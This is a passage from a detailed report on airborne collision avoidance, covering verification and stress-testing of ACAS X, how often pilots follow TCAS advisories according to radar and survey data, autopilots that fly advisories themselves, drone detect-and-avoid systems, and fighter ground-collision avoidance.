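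Researchers have instead proved when an advisory is safe. They use equations for the motion of both aircraft to derive a "safe region", a set of positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows a given advisory will avoid a near collision. If the aircraft are in that region when ACAS X issues the advisory, the guarantee applies. Earlier proofs of this kind assumed that the other aircraft flew in a straight line at constant speed, so they would not cover an encounter like Überlingen, where both aircraft changed their vertical speed.

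Cleaveland and colleagues relaxed this assumption by treating the encounter as a game between two pilots. The other pilot may change vertical speed, or in one of the models direction, in the most dangerous way possible. They used a computer program that checks proofs to establish conditions under which the first pilot always has a manoeuvre that prevents a near collision. The other aircraft's acceleration must stay within a known limit, and the first aircraft must be able to outmanoeuvre it.

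The game proofs allow for more kinds of behaviour by the other pilot than the earlier proofs did, but they establish only that a successful manoeuvre exists, which the pilot receiving the advisory still has to fly. The earlier proofs covered every way of complying with the advisory. Neither kind of proof shows that ACAS X always chooses an advisory inside its safe region. No proof could show that a suitable advisory is always available, because two aircraft may already be too close for a climb or descent to help. In that case, the optimised logic may issue no advisory.

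### Searching for likely failures

Lee and colleagues searched for the most plausible way for ACAS X to fail, using reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its choices by trial and error. Their program controlled the random events in a simulated encounter, such as a turn or a change in climb rate. It earned a reward for causing a near collision, and a larger one if the events leading to it were more probable.

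The program found near collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft. This is not a failure rate, because the program was designed to cause failures. In several cases, ACAS X ordered an aircraft to climb while it was above the other, but the two crossed in altitude during the five seconds before the pilots responded, so the climb began from below. In others, a pilot first moved against the advisory and then obeyed it, although ACAS X resolved most such cases.

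The program also caused near collisions in 25 of 100 encounters among three aircraft. In some of these, each aircraft received conflicting restrictions from the other two, and all three were then given the same vertical instruction, so they gained no separation by following it. Developers already knew that coordinating aircraft in pairs could have this effect, and were working on the problem for both ACAS X and TCAS.

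Another test ran both systems in 2,700 encounters and searched for cases in which only one failed. It found 28 sequences in which ACAS X allowed a near collision and TCAS did not, and 39 in which the reverse happened. Some of the ACAS X failures involved an aircraft that was turning while climbing very fast. TCAS resolved these encounters because it alerted earlier. ACAS X avoids needless alerts partly by waiting longer, and these failures are a drawback of that approach.

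### Neural networks for drones

The ACAS X variant for larger drones can also order turns. Its horizontal logic needs seven variables to describe the state, compared with five for the vertical logic, and each added variable multiplies the size of the table. Researchers have therefore trained neural networks to reproduce ACAS X tables in a much more compact form. But a network only approximates the table and might give a bad order in an untested situation.

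The networks were therefore among the first analysed with software that proves properties of neural networks. The software can check, for example, that a network's output is always an upward manoeuvre when both aircraft are flying level and the other is below. The proof covers every combination of inputs in the specified range, but establishes only that property. Katz and colleagues expect regulators to need new procedures before they can certify such systems.

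### The pilots in the models

The ACAS X stress tests and many of the risk ratios are based on the assumption that pilots comply perfectly after a fixed delay. *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories* (Londner and Moss, 2017) replaced this assumption with recorded behaviour from 80,955 US radar recordings in which TCAS had first ordered a climb or a descent. Only 56 per cent of pilots responded, even by the lenient test of reaching at least 400 feet per minute in the right direction within 15 seconds, when the order was for 1,500 feet per minute.

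They then simulated nearly four million encounters with several models of how pilots respond. The collision risk was lowest when every pilot complied and higher when all pilots had the same average chance of responding. It was higher still when that chance depended on the circumstances, such as whether the order reversed the aircraft's current climb or descent, because pilots were less likely to respond in the encounters that carried most of the risk. An average compliance rate therefore makes TCAS look safer than it is. The formula above has the same problem because it treats every encounter alike.

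Even the most detailed of these models applied the recorded behaviour to only about 20 per cent of the simulated encounters, by weight. The rest relied on the optimistic assumption that pilots complied fully. The radar data also did not include what controllers had said. Over Japan and at Überlingen, the crews who disobeyed TCAS had received a contrary instruction from a controller. If disobedience tends to occur in such encounters, a model that leaves controllers out will underestimate the danger.

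Unrealistic assumptions about pilots can also distort a comparison between two designs. Londner and Moss describe an encounter in which a descent appears safer than a climb if pilots follow both orders equally well. If real pilots are more likely to obey an order to climb, a system that orders the descent will perform worse in flight despite scoring better in the simulation.

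## How pilots respond: radar recordings, surveys and simulator trials

Estimates of how often pilots fail to follow a TCAS advisory correctly range from 1 per cent to more than 60 per cent. Much of the spread comes from how researchers define "follow" and where they get their data. Radar recordings show what an aircraft did but not why. Surveys collect pilots' reasons but depend on their memory and honesty. Simulators let researchers control the encounter, but crews know they are not in danger.

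### A year of European radar recordings

When TCAS issues an advisory, the aircraft's transponder reports it to radar stations on the ground. In a year of these reports from the busy core of European airspace, Drozdowski and Michalski (2020), in *What's Going On Up There?*, counted 1,373 advisories in just over nine million flight hours, or one every 6,567 hours. A pilot who flies 700 hours a year would expect one about every nine years.

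In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, a revised version of the full study, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) examined 1,176 first advisories that lasted at least eight seconds, since shorter ones may end before a pilot can respond. They could not score 144 of these, which only ruled out certain vertical speeds, because the transponder does not report those speed limits.

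They scored the rest with two tests, both of which appear in *Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance with Traffic Collision Avoidance System Advisories* (2022), guidance that IATA, the airlines' trade association, wrote with EUROCONTROL. The fixed test, which the researchers call Method A, compares the aircraft's vertical speed after eight seconds with the speed TCAS ordered. The pilot passes if the aircraft is no more than 300 feet per minute short of the ordered range or 200 beyond it. An aircraft that is still moving the wrong way counts as an opposite response. The adjusted test, Method B, is based on the vertical speed a pilot could have reached by then, allowing five seconds to react and a pull of 0.25 g.

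Suppose an aircraft is descending at 2,000 feet per minute when TCAS orders a climb. A pull of 0.25 g changes its vertical speed by about 483 feet per minute every second. At the eight-second mark, a pilot who responds exactly as the designers expect has been pulling for three seconds and has cut the descent rate by about 1,450 feet per minute, to about 550. This ideal response counts as opposite under the fixed test but correct under the adjusted one.

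The table gives the results at eight seconds. It leaves out excessive responses, which made up about 4 per cent of the total under both tests.

| Advisory (number scored) | Fixed test: followed | Fixed test: opposite | Adjusted test: followed | Adjusted test: weak | Adjusted test: no response | Adjusted test: opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb (148) | 22% | 18% | 30% | 41% | 24% | 3% |
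| Descend (122) | 25% | 6% | 34% | 35% | 23% | 4% |
| Level off (759) | 43% | 42% | 63% | 28% | 4% | 0.1% |
| All | 38% | 34% | 55% | 31% | 9% | 1% |

The first edition of the study used only the fixed test, and its figure of 34 per cent opposite responses spread quickly. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a notice from the international controllers' federation (IFATCA) and its pilots' counterpart, repeated the figure and called the trend alarming. But about nine-tenths of those opposite responses were to level-off advisories, which TCAS typically issues when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast towards its cleared altitude and another aircraft is at the next level. Michalski and Drozdowski found that in most of these cases the crew did stop the climb or descent, but late. In one case the crew took more than 20 seconds, and the aircraft still passed 952 feet apart.

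Results for advisories still active after 12 seconds support this reading, with 55 per cent counted as followed under the fixed test and 54 per cent under the adjusted test.

The adjusted test, by contrast, can undercount opposite responses. It counts a response as opposite only if the pilot changes vertical speed in the wrong direction, so a crew that keeps descending after an order to climb is scored as "no response", although the aircraft is moving against the advisory. In 81 cases TCAS ordered a descending aircraft to climb or a climbing one to descend. Twelve of those crews, or 15 per cent, made no measurable response or increased their vertical speed in the wrong direction. A single check at eight seconds can also miss pilots who start the wrong way and quickly correct themselves, a pattern that IATA reports across many aircraft types and airlines.

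### Climb and descend advisories

Even under the adjusted test, pilots fully followed only about a third of climb and descend advisories, and not all of the failures were due to slow responses. Of the 35 crews who had not responded to a climb advisory after eight seconds, none had begun to comply four seconds later, although 13 of the advisories had ended by then. Crews in level flight did worst. Of the 38 told to climb or descend, only two complied fully and 24 did not respond.

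Weak responses can also be harmful, because slow pilots greatly increased the risk in Lincoln Laboratory's simulations. In more than half of the roughly 30 cases where TCAS strengthened or reversed its first order, crews responded too weakly or in the wrong direction. The exact share is uncertain because there were so few cases.

Airline crews did better than others:

| Type of operation | Advisories scored | Fixed test: followed | Adjusted test: followed | Adjusted test: followed or weak |
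|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 763 | 41% | 59% | 88% |
| Cargo | 35 | 34% | 51% | 89% |
| Military and other | 46 | 33% | 41% | 61% |
| Business | 185 | 26% | 40% | 78% |

The cargo and military samples are too small to rank. Michalski and Drozdowski found no clear difference between Airbus and Boeing aircraft, or between aircraft registered inside and outside the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's member states. Embraer regional jets had the best record, at 72 per cent under the adjusted test.

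### Whether compliance increased separation

To see whether compliance mattered, the researchers took encounters in which the aircraft passed within 1,000 feet vertically and one nautical mile horizontally. They used only aircraft that had received a single advisory, and compared the average vertical gap at the closest point of approach. These are the results under the fixed test:

| Response | Climb advisories: average gap (encounters) | Descend advisories: average gap (encounters) |
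|---|---|---|
| Followed | 643 feet (1) | 407 feet (4) |
| Too weak | 331 feet (11) | 295 feet (12) |
| Opposite | 268 feet (8) | 60 feet (2) |

The pattern is consistent with TCAS working, but it is based on five crews who complied. The comparison also does not estimate how far apart the aircraft would have been without any manoeuvre, so it cannot measure how much separation the manoeuvres added.

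The relationship disappears for level-off advisories. When TCAS told climbing aircraft to level off, crews that the fixed test scored as responding in the opposite direction passed 872 feet from the other aircraft on average, compared with 615 feet for crews that complied. This difference does not mean that disobeying is safer, because many of these aircraft were already due to level off 1,000 feet apart and were safely separated whether or not the pilot responded in time.

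EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA not Followed* (2017) describes an analysis of 90 serious losses of separation between aircraft en route. Seven were in the most severe class, and in two of those seven a crew had not followed its TCAS advisory.

### American radar recordings

Londner and Moss found 56 per cent compliance in US recordings, compared with 30 to 34 per cent in Europe for climb and descend advisories, but their test was far more lenient. If every European response in the right direction counts, whatever its strength, about 73 per cent of European crews complied with these advisories. The comparison is rough, but it gives no reason to think that American crews obey TCAS more often.

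Approaches to parallel runways lower the US figure. Londner and Moss found 45 per cent compliance on these approaches and 62 per cent elsewhere. Of the crews who did not respond on a parallel approach, 92 per cent had received an order to climb, which would have meant abandoning the landing. They could often see the other aircraft, which can be a valid reason not to follow the order under US guidance.

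Away from parallel approaches, crews followed 69 per cent of descend orders and 58 per cent of climb orders. An earlier American study, by Olson and Olszta (2010), found lower compliance, at 59 per cent for descents and 41 per cent for climbs. Research on climb advisories by Pritchett and Fleming (2013), cited by Londner and Moss, also found that crews were reluctant to reverse the aircraft's current movement.

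As in Europe, aircraft whose crews responded passed farther apart vertically. Many crews who did not respond passed almost exactly 500 or 1,000 feet above or below the other aircraft. These are the standard vertical separations, which suggests that controllers or procedures were already keeping many of them apart. An analysis cited by Londner and Moss found that 51 per cent of US advisories come when the aircraft are already 500 feet apart in altitude.

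### Flights with advisories switched off

TCAS has a "TA-only" setting, in which it gives traffic advisories but no resolution advisories, so the crew has no resolution advisory to follow. Pilots may properly select this setting when the aircraft might be unable to climb as ordered, for example after an engine failure.

Michalski and Drozdowski checked 122,068 airline flights over 14 days. In 696 of them, or 0.6 per cent, the aircraft reported this setting for at least five minutes above 10,000 feet. The researchers excluded lower altitudes because crews sometimes use the setting briefly on parallel approaches. They believe most of the 696 cases were mistakes. Other traffic still appears on the cockpit display, so a crew may not notice that it has lost half of the system. Some aircraft reported the setting on as many as ten days, which suggests a technical fault.

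On another 1,715 flights, or 1.4 per cent, TCAS was not working, switched off or not installed. European rules generally let an aircraft fly for up to ten days with a broken TCAS, but Germany allows only three. Fourteen aircraft reported an inoperative system on all 14 days.

These shares are small, but an aircraft without resolution advisories also weakens the protection of others. A second aircraft's TCAS can still issue a resolution advisory to its own crew, but it can't coordinate the manoeuvre with the first aircraft.

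### What pilots say they do

*TCAS RA not followed*, by Blajev and Drozdowski, describes an online survey of pilots that EUROCONTROL and IATA ran at the end of 2016. Of the 3,800 pilots who took part, from 95 countries, 1,387 had received an advisory in the previous five years. Of the 1,321 who answered the follow-up questions, 194, or 15 per cent, recalled at least one advisory that they could not follow or did not follow precisely.

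The 15 per cent is a share of pilots, some of whom had received several advisories. EUROCONTROL estimated from the answers that crews did not follow about 229 of at least 2,048 advisories, or 11 per cent. EUROCONTROL's flyer *TCAS RA Not Followed* wrongly gives 15 per cent as the share of advisories. It also gives a figure of 6 per cent for opposite responses, but this is a share of the advisories that pilots did not follow (eight out of 139). The share of all advisories is about 0.6 per cent.

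Pilots gave these reasons for not following an advisory:

| Reason | Share of 131 answers |
|---|---|
| Saw the other aircraft, or was avoiding it by eye | 45% |
| The advisory ended before the crew could respond | 15% |
| Too close to the ground | 11% |
| Did not trust TCAS | 5% |
| Approach to parallel or closely spaced runways | 5% |
| Contrary instruction from a controller | 4% |
| Other | 15% |

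EUROCONTROL judged that about 38 per cent of the answers might describe legitimate reasons, such as proximity to the ground or an advisory that ended too soon. Of the remaining answers, 73 per cent cited sightings.

One incident in the same study shows the danger of relying on sight. The crew of a BAe 125 business jet were descending to land when TCAS ordered a climb. They could see a light aircraft ahead and kept descending, without realising that it was descending too. The two aircraft passed at the same height, 0.2 nautical miles apart. Following the order would have separated them vertically by more than 250 feet.

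In another case, the captain of a Boeing 777 did not follow a TCAS order to descend through the altitude of a business jet below, because the display made him think this would bring the two closer together. They passed half a nautical mile apart horizontally and 100 to 200 feet apart vertically. His worry was natural, but the display shows where the traffic is now, while TCAS calculates where it will be at the closest point of approach.

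Only five pilots blamed a contrary instruction from a controller, so the kind of conflict that caused the Überlingen collision seems to account for little everyday non-compliance. This doesn't show that crews usually follow TCAS in such conflicts, because neither the survey nor the radar studies counted how often controllers contradicted an advisory.

### Why the survey and the radar disagree

The survey's rate of unfollowed advisories, 11 per cent, is far below the 45 per cent that failed the adjusted radar test. To help locate the gap, the next table divides the 11 per cent according to the survey's breakdown of 139 unfollowed advisories.

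| Response | Survey, share of all advisories | Radar, adjusted test |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | 89% | 55% |
| Too weak | 4% | 31% |
| No response | 5% | 9% |
| Excessive | 1% | 4% |
| Opposite | 0.6% | 1% |

Weak responses account for most of the difference. Pilots report few of them, but they appear in almost a third of cases recorded by radar. The most likely explanation is that many pilots who manoeuvre too gently or too late believe they have followed the advisory. A pilot remembers climbing when told to, but probably not the vertical speed eight seconds after the advisory. Pilot reports and radar recordings match much more closely for crews who did nothing or went the wrong way.

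Pilots' reluctance to admit breaking the rules probably explains some of the rest. Of the 194 pilots who said they had not followed an advisory, 55 declined to say how many times it had happened. However, pilots with advisories to report do not seem to be overrepresented in the sample. At the rate recorded by the European radar, a pilot who flew 700 hours a year would have received 0.53 advisories on average in five years, and the respondents reported an average of at least 0.54.

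Pilots may also remember dramatic advisories better. Climb orders made up about a third of the advisories pilots described in the survey but only 13 per cent of those recorded on radar. Orders to level off or adjust vertical speed made up just over a quarter of the survey advisories, while level-off orders alone made up 65 per cent of those on radar. Some of the difference could be due to airspace, since the survey was worldwide.

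The survey and the radar recordings also conflict on how much sightings matter. In the survey, 46 per cent of unfollowed advisories came below 3,000 feet, where pilots can see other aircraft more easily, compared with 13 per cent of followed ones. But under the fixed radar test, crews followed only 16 per cent of climb and descend advisories above 29,000 feet, compared with 28 per cent between 3,000 and 10,000 feet. Sightings may explain most of the refusals that pilots remember, but probably not most of the poor responses on radar.

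Older estimates vary for similar reasons. IATA searched safety databases for key words, a method that can find only reported cases, and put non-compliance at about 4 per cent worldwide and 1 per cent in Europe. Data from 2011, which EUROCONTROL also cites, put non-compliance at 35 per cent for flights en route: 21 per cent flew at the wrong vertical speed, 11 per cent did not react and 3 per cent flew in the opposite direction.

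Flight recorder data would settle much of this, because it captures the timing and the pilot's control inputs in detail. Airlines regularly use it to check their own crews but typically do not share the results, according to Drozdowski and Michalski. IATA pools anonymous recorder data from many airlines, and its database held 2,434 advisories from January 2017 to October 2021. IATA uses the database to track how often advisories occur and at what altitude, but the data could also show how pilots respond.

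### Simulators and training

Most airline pilots practise TCAS manoeuvres in a simulator every year, but the exercises cover easy cases better than hard ones. According to EUROCONTROL, only around 30 per cent of pilots had trained for advisories that cross the other aircraft's altitude, and none reported practising a reversal.

Such a gap contributed to an incident near Sudbury, Canada, in October 2016. Two Dash 8 airliners came within 0.4 nautical miles of each other at the same altitude after one captain manoeuvred against a "maintain vertical speed" advisory. According to IATA, his airline's simulator exercises covered only climb and descend advisories and their reversals, so he probably had little experience of the one he received. The airline's procedures also permitted his manoeuvre.

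The survey suggests that training also affects whether pilots follow advisories. Of the pilots describing an advisory they had followed, 46 per cent said that instructors warned them in advance when a simulator session would include one, compared with 58 per cent of those describing an advisory they had not followed. Blajev and Drozdowski also report that 75 per cent of the first group had trained within the previous six months, compared with 64 per cent of the second.

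The difference in advance warnings is larger than chance would usually produce, but it does not prove the EUROCONTROL flyer's claim that surprise exercises improve compliance. Airlines that surprise their crews may also train them better in other ways, or fly in places where advisories are easier to follow.

Researchers could separate these explanations by randomly assigning crews to announced or surprise exercises and later giving all of them the same encounters in a simulator. They could also test a new display, or an autopilot that flies the manoeuvre, much as Inagaki tested displays and automation for engine failures during takeoff.

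Simulator trials cannot establish how often pilots comply with advisories in service. Crews in a trial expect something to happen, and may receive more advisories in an afternoon than in a whole career. They also have no passengers at risk and no real aircraft to see outside, and seeing the other aircraft is the main reason pilots give for not following TCAS. Trials are therefore more useful for comparing two designs than for predicting how often pilots will comply with either.

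### Automation, training or better advisories

Automation can help most with weak and excessive responses, because the crew has accepted the order but flies it inaccurately. If every such response on the European recordings had been accurate, compliance under the adjusted test would have risen from 55 to about 90 per cent. EUROCONTROL reviewed the safeguards available to crews and identified only one that could limit the harm from an incorrect response: an autopilot or flight director able to fly the advisory.

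The gain could be smaller in practice, because some weak responses may be deliberate. Michalski and Drozdowski mention a common belief that pilots often delay levelling off until they reach the altitude their controller assigned. A pilot who wants to delay could disconnect the autopilot.

Many level-off advisories could be avoided. IFATCA advises pilots to reduce their vertical speed to 1,500 feet per minute for the last 1,000 feet before levelling off, and controllers to avoid assigning vertical speeds that prevent this. ACAS X should also reduce the number of alerts. The survey gives little reason to expect that fewer alerts would improve compliance with the rest, since only six of 131 answers cited distrust of TCAS.

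Refusals to follow an advisory are the hardest to address. About 10 per cent of European crews did nothing or went the wrong way, and a crew determined to refuse can still disconnect the autopilot. EUROCONTROL recommends training to persuade pilots that seeing the other aircraft is no reason to ignore an advisory. This is sensible because crews have badly misjudged other aircraft by eye, but so far the evidence that training changes their behaviour is only correlational. Removing the pilot's ability to refuse would be more certain to work, but pilots could then no longer reject an advisory that would fly the aircraft into the ground or a stall.

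## Autopilots that fly the advisory themselves

On most airliners, a crew that receives an advisory disconnects the autopilot and flies the manoeuvre by hand, in line with IATA guidance. Many Airbus aircraft have a mode in which the autopilot stays on and flies the manoeuvre itself. The pilot can override the manoeuvre but still has the same duty to obey the advisory.

### How the autopilot responds

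According to Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts*, a traffic advisory arms the autopilot's TCAS mode and a resolution advisory engages it. The autopilot then aims for a vertical speed 200 feet per minute inside the range that TCAS permits. When the advisory is to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, for example, it climbs at 1,700. After "Clear of conflict", it heads back towards the crew's selected altitude at 1,000 feet per minute, and the pilot adjusts the path to follow the controller's instructions.

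The margin is there to help the pilots monitor the manoeuvre. Airbus found in trials that a needle exactly on the edge of the green band could mislead them, according to *SPR for automatic responses to ACAS RAs* from SESAR, the European Union's research programme on air traffic management. An order to level off has no margin, so the autopilot aims for zero vertical speed. If an advisory only forbids certain vertical speeds and the aircraft is already outside the forbidden range, the autopilot keeps its present vertical speed and still levels off at the selected altitude.

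The margin also adds some separation. In the earlier worked example, a pilot who reacted after five seconds gained about 710 feet. An autopilot that started after four seconds, pulled the same 0.25 g and climbed at 1,700 feet per minute would gain about 830 feet.

Pilots can take over at any time, either by disconnecting the autopilot and following the flight director, a set of bars on the display that show how to steer, or by going back to the standard manual procedure. SESAR's requirements let a crew cancel the automatic response during an advisory but not block it in advance. A crew that does not intend to follow resolution advisories has to select the TA-only setting. SESAR considers this safer than leaving the advisories on and ignoring them, because the other aircraft's TCAS may have coordinated its manoeuvre with an advisory that the crew is not following.

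### Levelling off more gently

A companion Airbus function is meant to prevent needless advisories when an aircraft is about to level off safely above or below another. If a traffic advisory comes when the aircraft is close to its selected altitude, the function makes the autopilot slow the climb or descent earlier than usual. Airbus says this is transparent to the pilot, who sees the usual mode changes.

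SESAR's *Altitude capture laws improving compatibility with ACAS* summarises simulations of encounters where an aircraft was levelling off. The function made an advisory 30 times less likely in these encounters, and 70 times less likely with an added protection against repeated traffic advisories. Most advisories in the European radar recordings were orders to level off, so widespread use of the function could prevent many of them.

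SESAR's *VR-TCAP Validation report for new possible altitude capture laws* found that the function could add advisories in one rare type of encounter and produce repeated traffic advisories, but judged both effects acceptable. EUROCONTROL points out that a crew told to hold a particular vertical speed may have to stop the function from reducing it.

Crews must not manoeuvre on a traffic advisory. This function can change the aircraft's path in response to one because it keeps the aircraft within its clearance and only slows its approach to the assigned altitude. An accident investigation board had recommended that EASA study whether certification of how autopilots level off should take TCAS alert thresholds into account. EASA invited proposals for a suitable rule, according to its *CRD to NPA 18/2006* (2007). Airbus has fitted its function to new A380s since July 2013, to new A330s since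 October 2017 at the latest and to new A320-family aircraft since early 2021, and all A350s have it.

### Evidence from service

Airbus analysed more than 130,000 flights by its A350s and A380s, and found that crews left the autopilot on in 91 per cent of advisories. This figure measures how often crews accepted the automation, but not how far apart the aircraft passed or how they would have fared under manual control. In the other 9 per cent of advisories, crews may still have complied by flying the manoeuvre by hand.

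Airbus does not report how many advisories the analysis covered. EUROCONTROL gives a rate of one per 1,050 flights for long-haul fleets, which would mean only about 120 advisories. That many is enough to show that most crews accept the function, but far too few to measure its effect on collisions.

The function was much less likely to be active on older Airbus aircraft. In September 2021 it was active on 33 per cent of A330s and 31 per cent of A320-family aircraft. Some of the others already had the necessary equipment, so their airlines only had to activate the function. EUROCONTROL's April 2025 guide still gave the 2021 figures. The shares have probably risen since, because Airbus now installs the function by default on new aircraft.

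The European radar study offers little independent evidence. Michalski and Drozdowski found no clear difference in compliance between Airbus and Boeing aircraft, but their recordings date from the late 2010s, when probably no more than a third of the A320s and A330s had the function active. A more useful test would compare flight recorder data from the same aircraft types with and without the function.

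### Compliance matters more than precision

The best evidence on safety comes from a 2011 simulation study, SESAR's *VR-APFD Validation report for automatic responses to ACAS RA*, which Airbus helped to review. It asked what would happen if every aircraft with TCAS responded automatically. In the baseline, pilots flew by hand and 20 per cent of them ignored their advisories, while the rest responded exactly as TCAS expects. This gave a risk ratio of 0.323. The table shows the results with automatic response on all these aircraft and a pull of 0.25 g:

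| Delay before the autopilot manoeuvres | Risk ratio if 20% of crews still refuse | Risk ratio if all crews comply |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 0.303 | 0.116 |
| 4 seconds | 0.309 | 0.125 |
| 5 seconds | 0.330 | 0.155 |
| 7 seconds | 0.386 | 0.229 |

With a four-second delay, automation barely reduces the risk if the same crews still refuse to follow the advisory, but cuts it by about 60 per cent if every crew complies. More accurate flying therefore accounts for only about 7 per cent of the total gain. This is partly because the pilots who responded in the baseline did so perfectly, but the baseline rose only to 0.332 when SESAR gave them more realistic delays and pulls.

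This result makes it less likely that automation would help mainly by correcting weak responses. Lincoln Laboratory's slow pilots greatly increased the risk, but they responded very late and weakly, and milder inaccuracies seem to matter much less. If so, most of the benefit would come from automation responding for crews who would otherwise do nothing.

Automation may well change what those crews do. A pilot flying by hand can ignore an advisory by doing nothing, but has to intervene to stop an autopilot that is responding to one. This makes the 91 per cent figure encouraging. Even if the remaining 9 per cent of crews had all ignored their advisories, interpolating linearly between SESAR's two results for a four-second delay gives a risk ratio of about 0.21, well below the baseline.

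A slow autopilot can be worse than manual flying. The simulated autopilots took as long to respond to a strengthened or reversed order as to the first one, whereas TCAS is designed for a faster response to these later orders. SESAR recommended a delay of no more than four seconds. Its formal requirements also allow five seconds with a stronger pull of 0.30 g, while EUROCONTROL describes five seconds with 0.25 g as permissible. In the table, five seconds with 0.25 g is slightly worse than manual flying if crews refuse as often as before, and much better if they all comply.

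A dependable autopilot could also let TCAS wait longer before issuing an order. SESAR tested advisories that came three seconds later than usual, with an autopilot that responded in two seconds. The collision risk was still about 60 per cent below the baseline, and TCAS issued fewer reversals and fewer needless orders to aircraft that were levelling off. But in at least one encounter, the delay brought the aircraft much closer together. With the usual timing, TCAS ordered a descent and the aircraft passed 1,200 feet apart. With the later timing, it ordered a climb through the other aircraft's altitude, the other aircraft then climbed too, and they passed 50 feet apart.

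### Permitted but not required

EASA has certified the automatic response to TCAS advisories for the A380. FlightGlobal reported that the autopilot flies the manoeuvre unless the pilot overrides it. Regulators could treat the function as another autopilot mode, and it carries out an order the crew is already required to follow. After consulting EASA and national authorities, SESAR (2013) concluded that existing regulations were sufficient. In March 2014, the standards body EUROCAE published a specification for autopilots coupled to TCAS.

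Neither the European equipment regulation nor the US guidance requires an autopilot that can fly the advisories.

The International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) set out its conditions for automatic collision avoidance in *Automatic Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto ACAS)* (2014). It wanted pilots to get a warning before the aircraft changes its path, and to be able to disengage the autopilot before or during the manoeuvre. Manoeuvres also had to be gentle enough to avoid injuries in the cabin, and the federation wanted no automatic response below 1,500 feet above the ground, to avoid nuisance activations during takeoff and landing. The Airbus mode uses TCAS's own low-altitude limits, which allow advisories down to about 1,000 feet.

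The main argument for making the function compulsory is that it would improve compliance with advisories. It could also spare passengers some violent manoeuvres, because the autopilot limits the pull. Airlines deciding whether to pay for the function have reason to undervalue it, because it also protects people on other aircraft. In SESAR's simulations, fitting it to only half of the aircraft with TCAS reduced the risk ratio from 0.323 to 0.220 if every crew with the function complied.

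One practical objection to a mandate is that in April 2025 the function was not yet available on aircraft with ACAS Xa. A mandate then would have kept airlines on TCAS, although ACAS Xa appears to be safer and alerts less often. The function was also unavailable for the A340, and SESAR's requirements are written for aircraft with automatic thrust control. A mandate covering every airliner would therefore mean expensive changes to some older aircraft, or exemptions for them.

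Pilots still need to know the manual procedure, because the automatic mode may fail or the aircraft may not have it. Airbus says airlines can operate a mixed fleet, since crews can check a table before the flight and the display shows whether the mode is armed. That is probably manageable, but crews then have two procedures to remember for an event they may meet once in several years. Airbus cites a recommendation to practise TCAS procedures at least once every three years, which seems too infrequent to stay proficient in both.

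Requiring the function only on new aircraft would be easier to justify than requiring it on all aircraft, because it avoids most of the retrofit cost. Neither the simulations nor Airbus's figures support removing the override. Crews follow every advisory in SESAR's full-compliance simulations, so these do not test whether crews who refuse sometimes have a good reason.

### Drones that lose their radio link

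A remote pilot controls a drone through a radio link, which delays every command and may fail. The Global Hawk simulations showed that a long delay alone is dangerous. If the link fails, only the drone itself can carry out an advisory.

Detect-and-avoid equipment is meant to replace the lookout of a pilot on board. As EUROCONTROL describes it, the equipment first warns the remote pilot early enough to ask a controller for a new clearance. If a collision threatens, it gives the pilot a manoeuvre to fly. If the pilot does not respond, it starts the manoeuvre itself, then notifies the pilot and, if possible, the controller. The pilot can end the manoeuvre while the link to the aircraft is working.

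The two main ACAS X versions for drones treat automatic response differently:

| | ACAS Xu | ACAS sXu |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Larger drones | Small drones, typically under 25 kg |
| Who responds | Remote pilot or the drone itself | Normally the drone itself |
| Expected time to start the first manoeuvre | 5 seconds | 1 second if automatic, 5 to 10 if a pilot responds |
| Usual climb or descent order | 1,000 feet per minute | 500 feet per minute |
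| Coordination with TCAS | Vertical manoeuvres only | None |

The standard for ACAS Xu defines advisories as indications to "flight crew and/or aircraft systems", according to the extract on GlobalSpec, and notes that ICAO gives them priority over controllers' clearances. Automatic response is covered by a separate detect-and-avoid standard, which includes an option for the pilot to override it, and is not part of the ACAS Xu equipment. A drone that had ACAS Xu but no automatic response would therefore not be protected by its advisories after losing the link to its pilot.

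The designers of ACAS sXu, which is for small drones, assumed from the start that the response would be automatic. Speed is especially important because these drones have no transponders, so an airliner's TCAS cannot detect them and the drone has to do all the manoeuvring. ACAS sXu also prioritises avoiding other aircraft over avoiding terrain and obstacles, a choice that would be much harder to defend if the drone carried people.

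Drones can turn as well as climb and descend, which complicates coordination. Katz and colleagues explain that two aircraft should turn in the same direction when they meet head-on, such as both to their right, but in opposite directions when one is overtaking the other. When their paths cross, the best combination is less clear. ACAS Xu uses a separate optimised table to choose which turn to rule out for the other aircraft. Some manufacturers sell their own avoidance systems, whose manoeuvres may not be compatible with those of TCAS or ACAS X.

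The rules are still incomplete. ICAO's *Annex 10, Volume VI* (2021), which applies from 26 November 2026, covers the radio link between the remote pilot and the aircraft. IFATCA stresses that delays and lost links need special emergency procedures. According to EUROCONTROL, regulators had not published a decision on the operation of detect-and-avoid systems as of April 2025. National rules are beginning to address the subject. *Operation of Aircraft* (2025), from the Civil Aviation Authority of Fiji, has a section on detect-and-avoid capability and others on remotely piloted aircraft that carry passengers.

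Katz and colleagues describe flight tests of ACAS Xa, which is for crewed aircraft, so the tests do not show how well a drone carries out its own advisories. Katz and colleagues also list returning to the original path as unfinished work. An airliner's crew can ask a controller before returning to its route, but a drone with no link may have to find its own way back without causing another conflict.

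## Automatic ground collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

A fighter pilot can lose consciousness when a hard turn drains blood from the brain, or lose track of which way is up in cloud or darkness. If the aircraft is then about to hit the ground, Auto GCAS pulls it away and returns control to the pilot, who can also cancel the manoeuvre.

### Why warnings were not enough

*Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to accidents in which a pilot flies an undamaged aircraft into the ground. The Air Force Research Laboratory, which helped to develop the automatic ground collision avoidance system, has put ground collisions at roughly half of F-16 losses. The lower figure is probably right, because the laboratory's "half" looks like the total for ground and mid-air collisions combined. Mid-air collisions make up another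 24 per cent of losses, and Air Force Magazine reports that they destroy almost as many aircraft as ground collisions do.

Some of these pilots are distracted or fixed on a target, and others are disoriented or unconscious. A pilot who passes out under high g is incapacitated for 12 seconds on average and needs another 15 to recover, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025). A fighter can fall from 17,000 feet to the ground in about 15 seconds.

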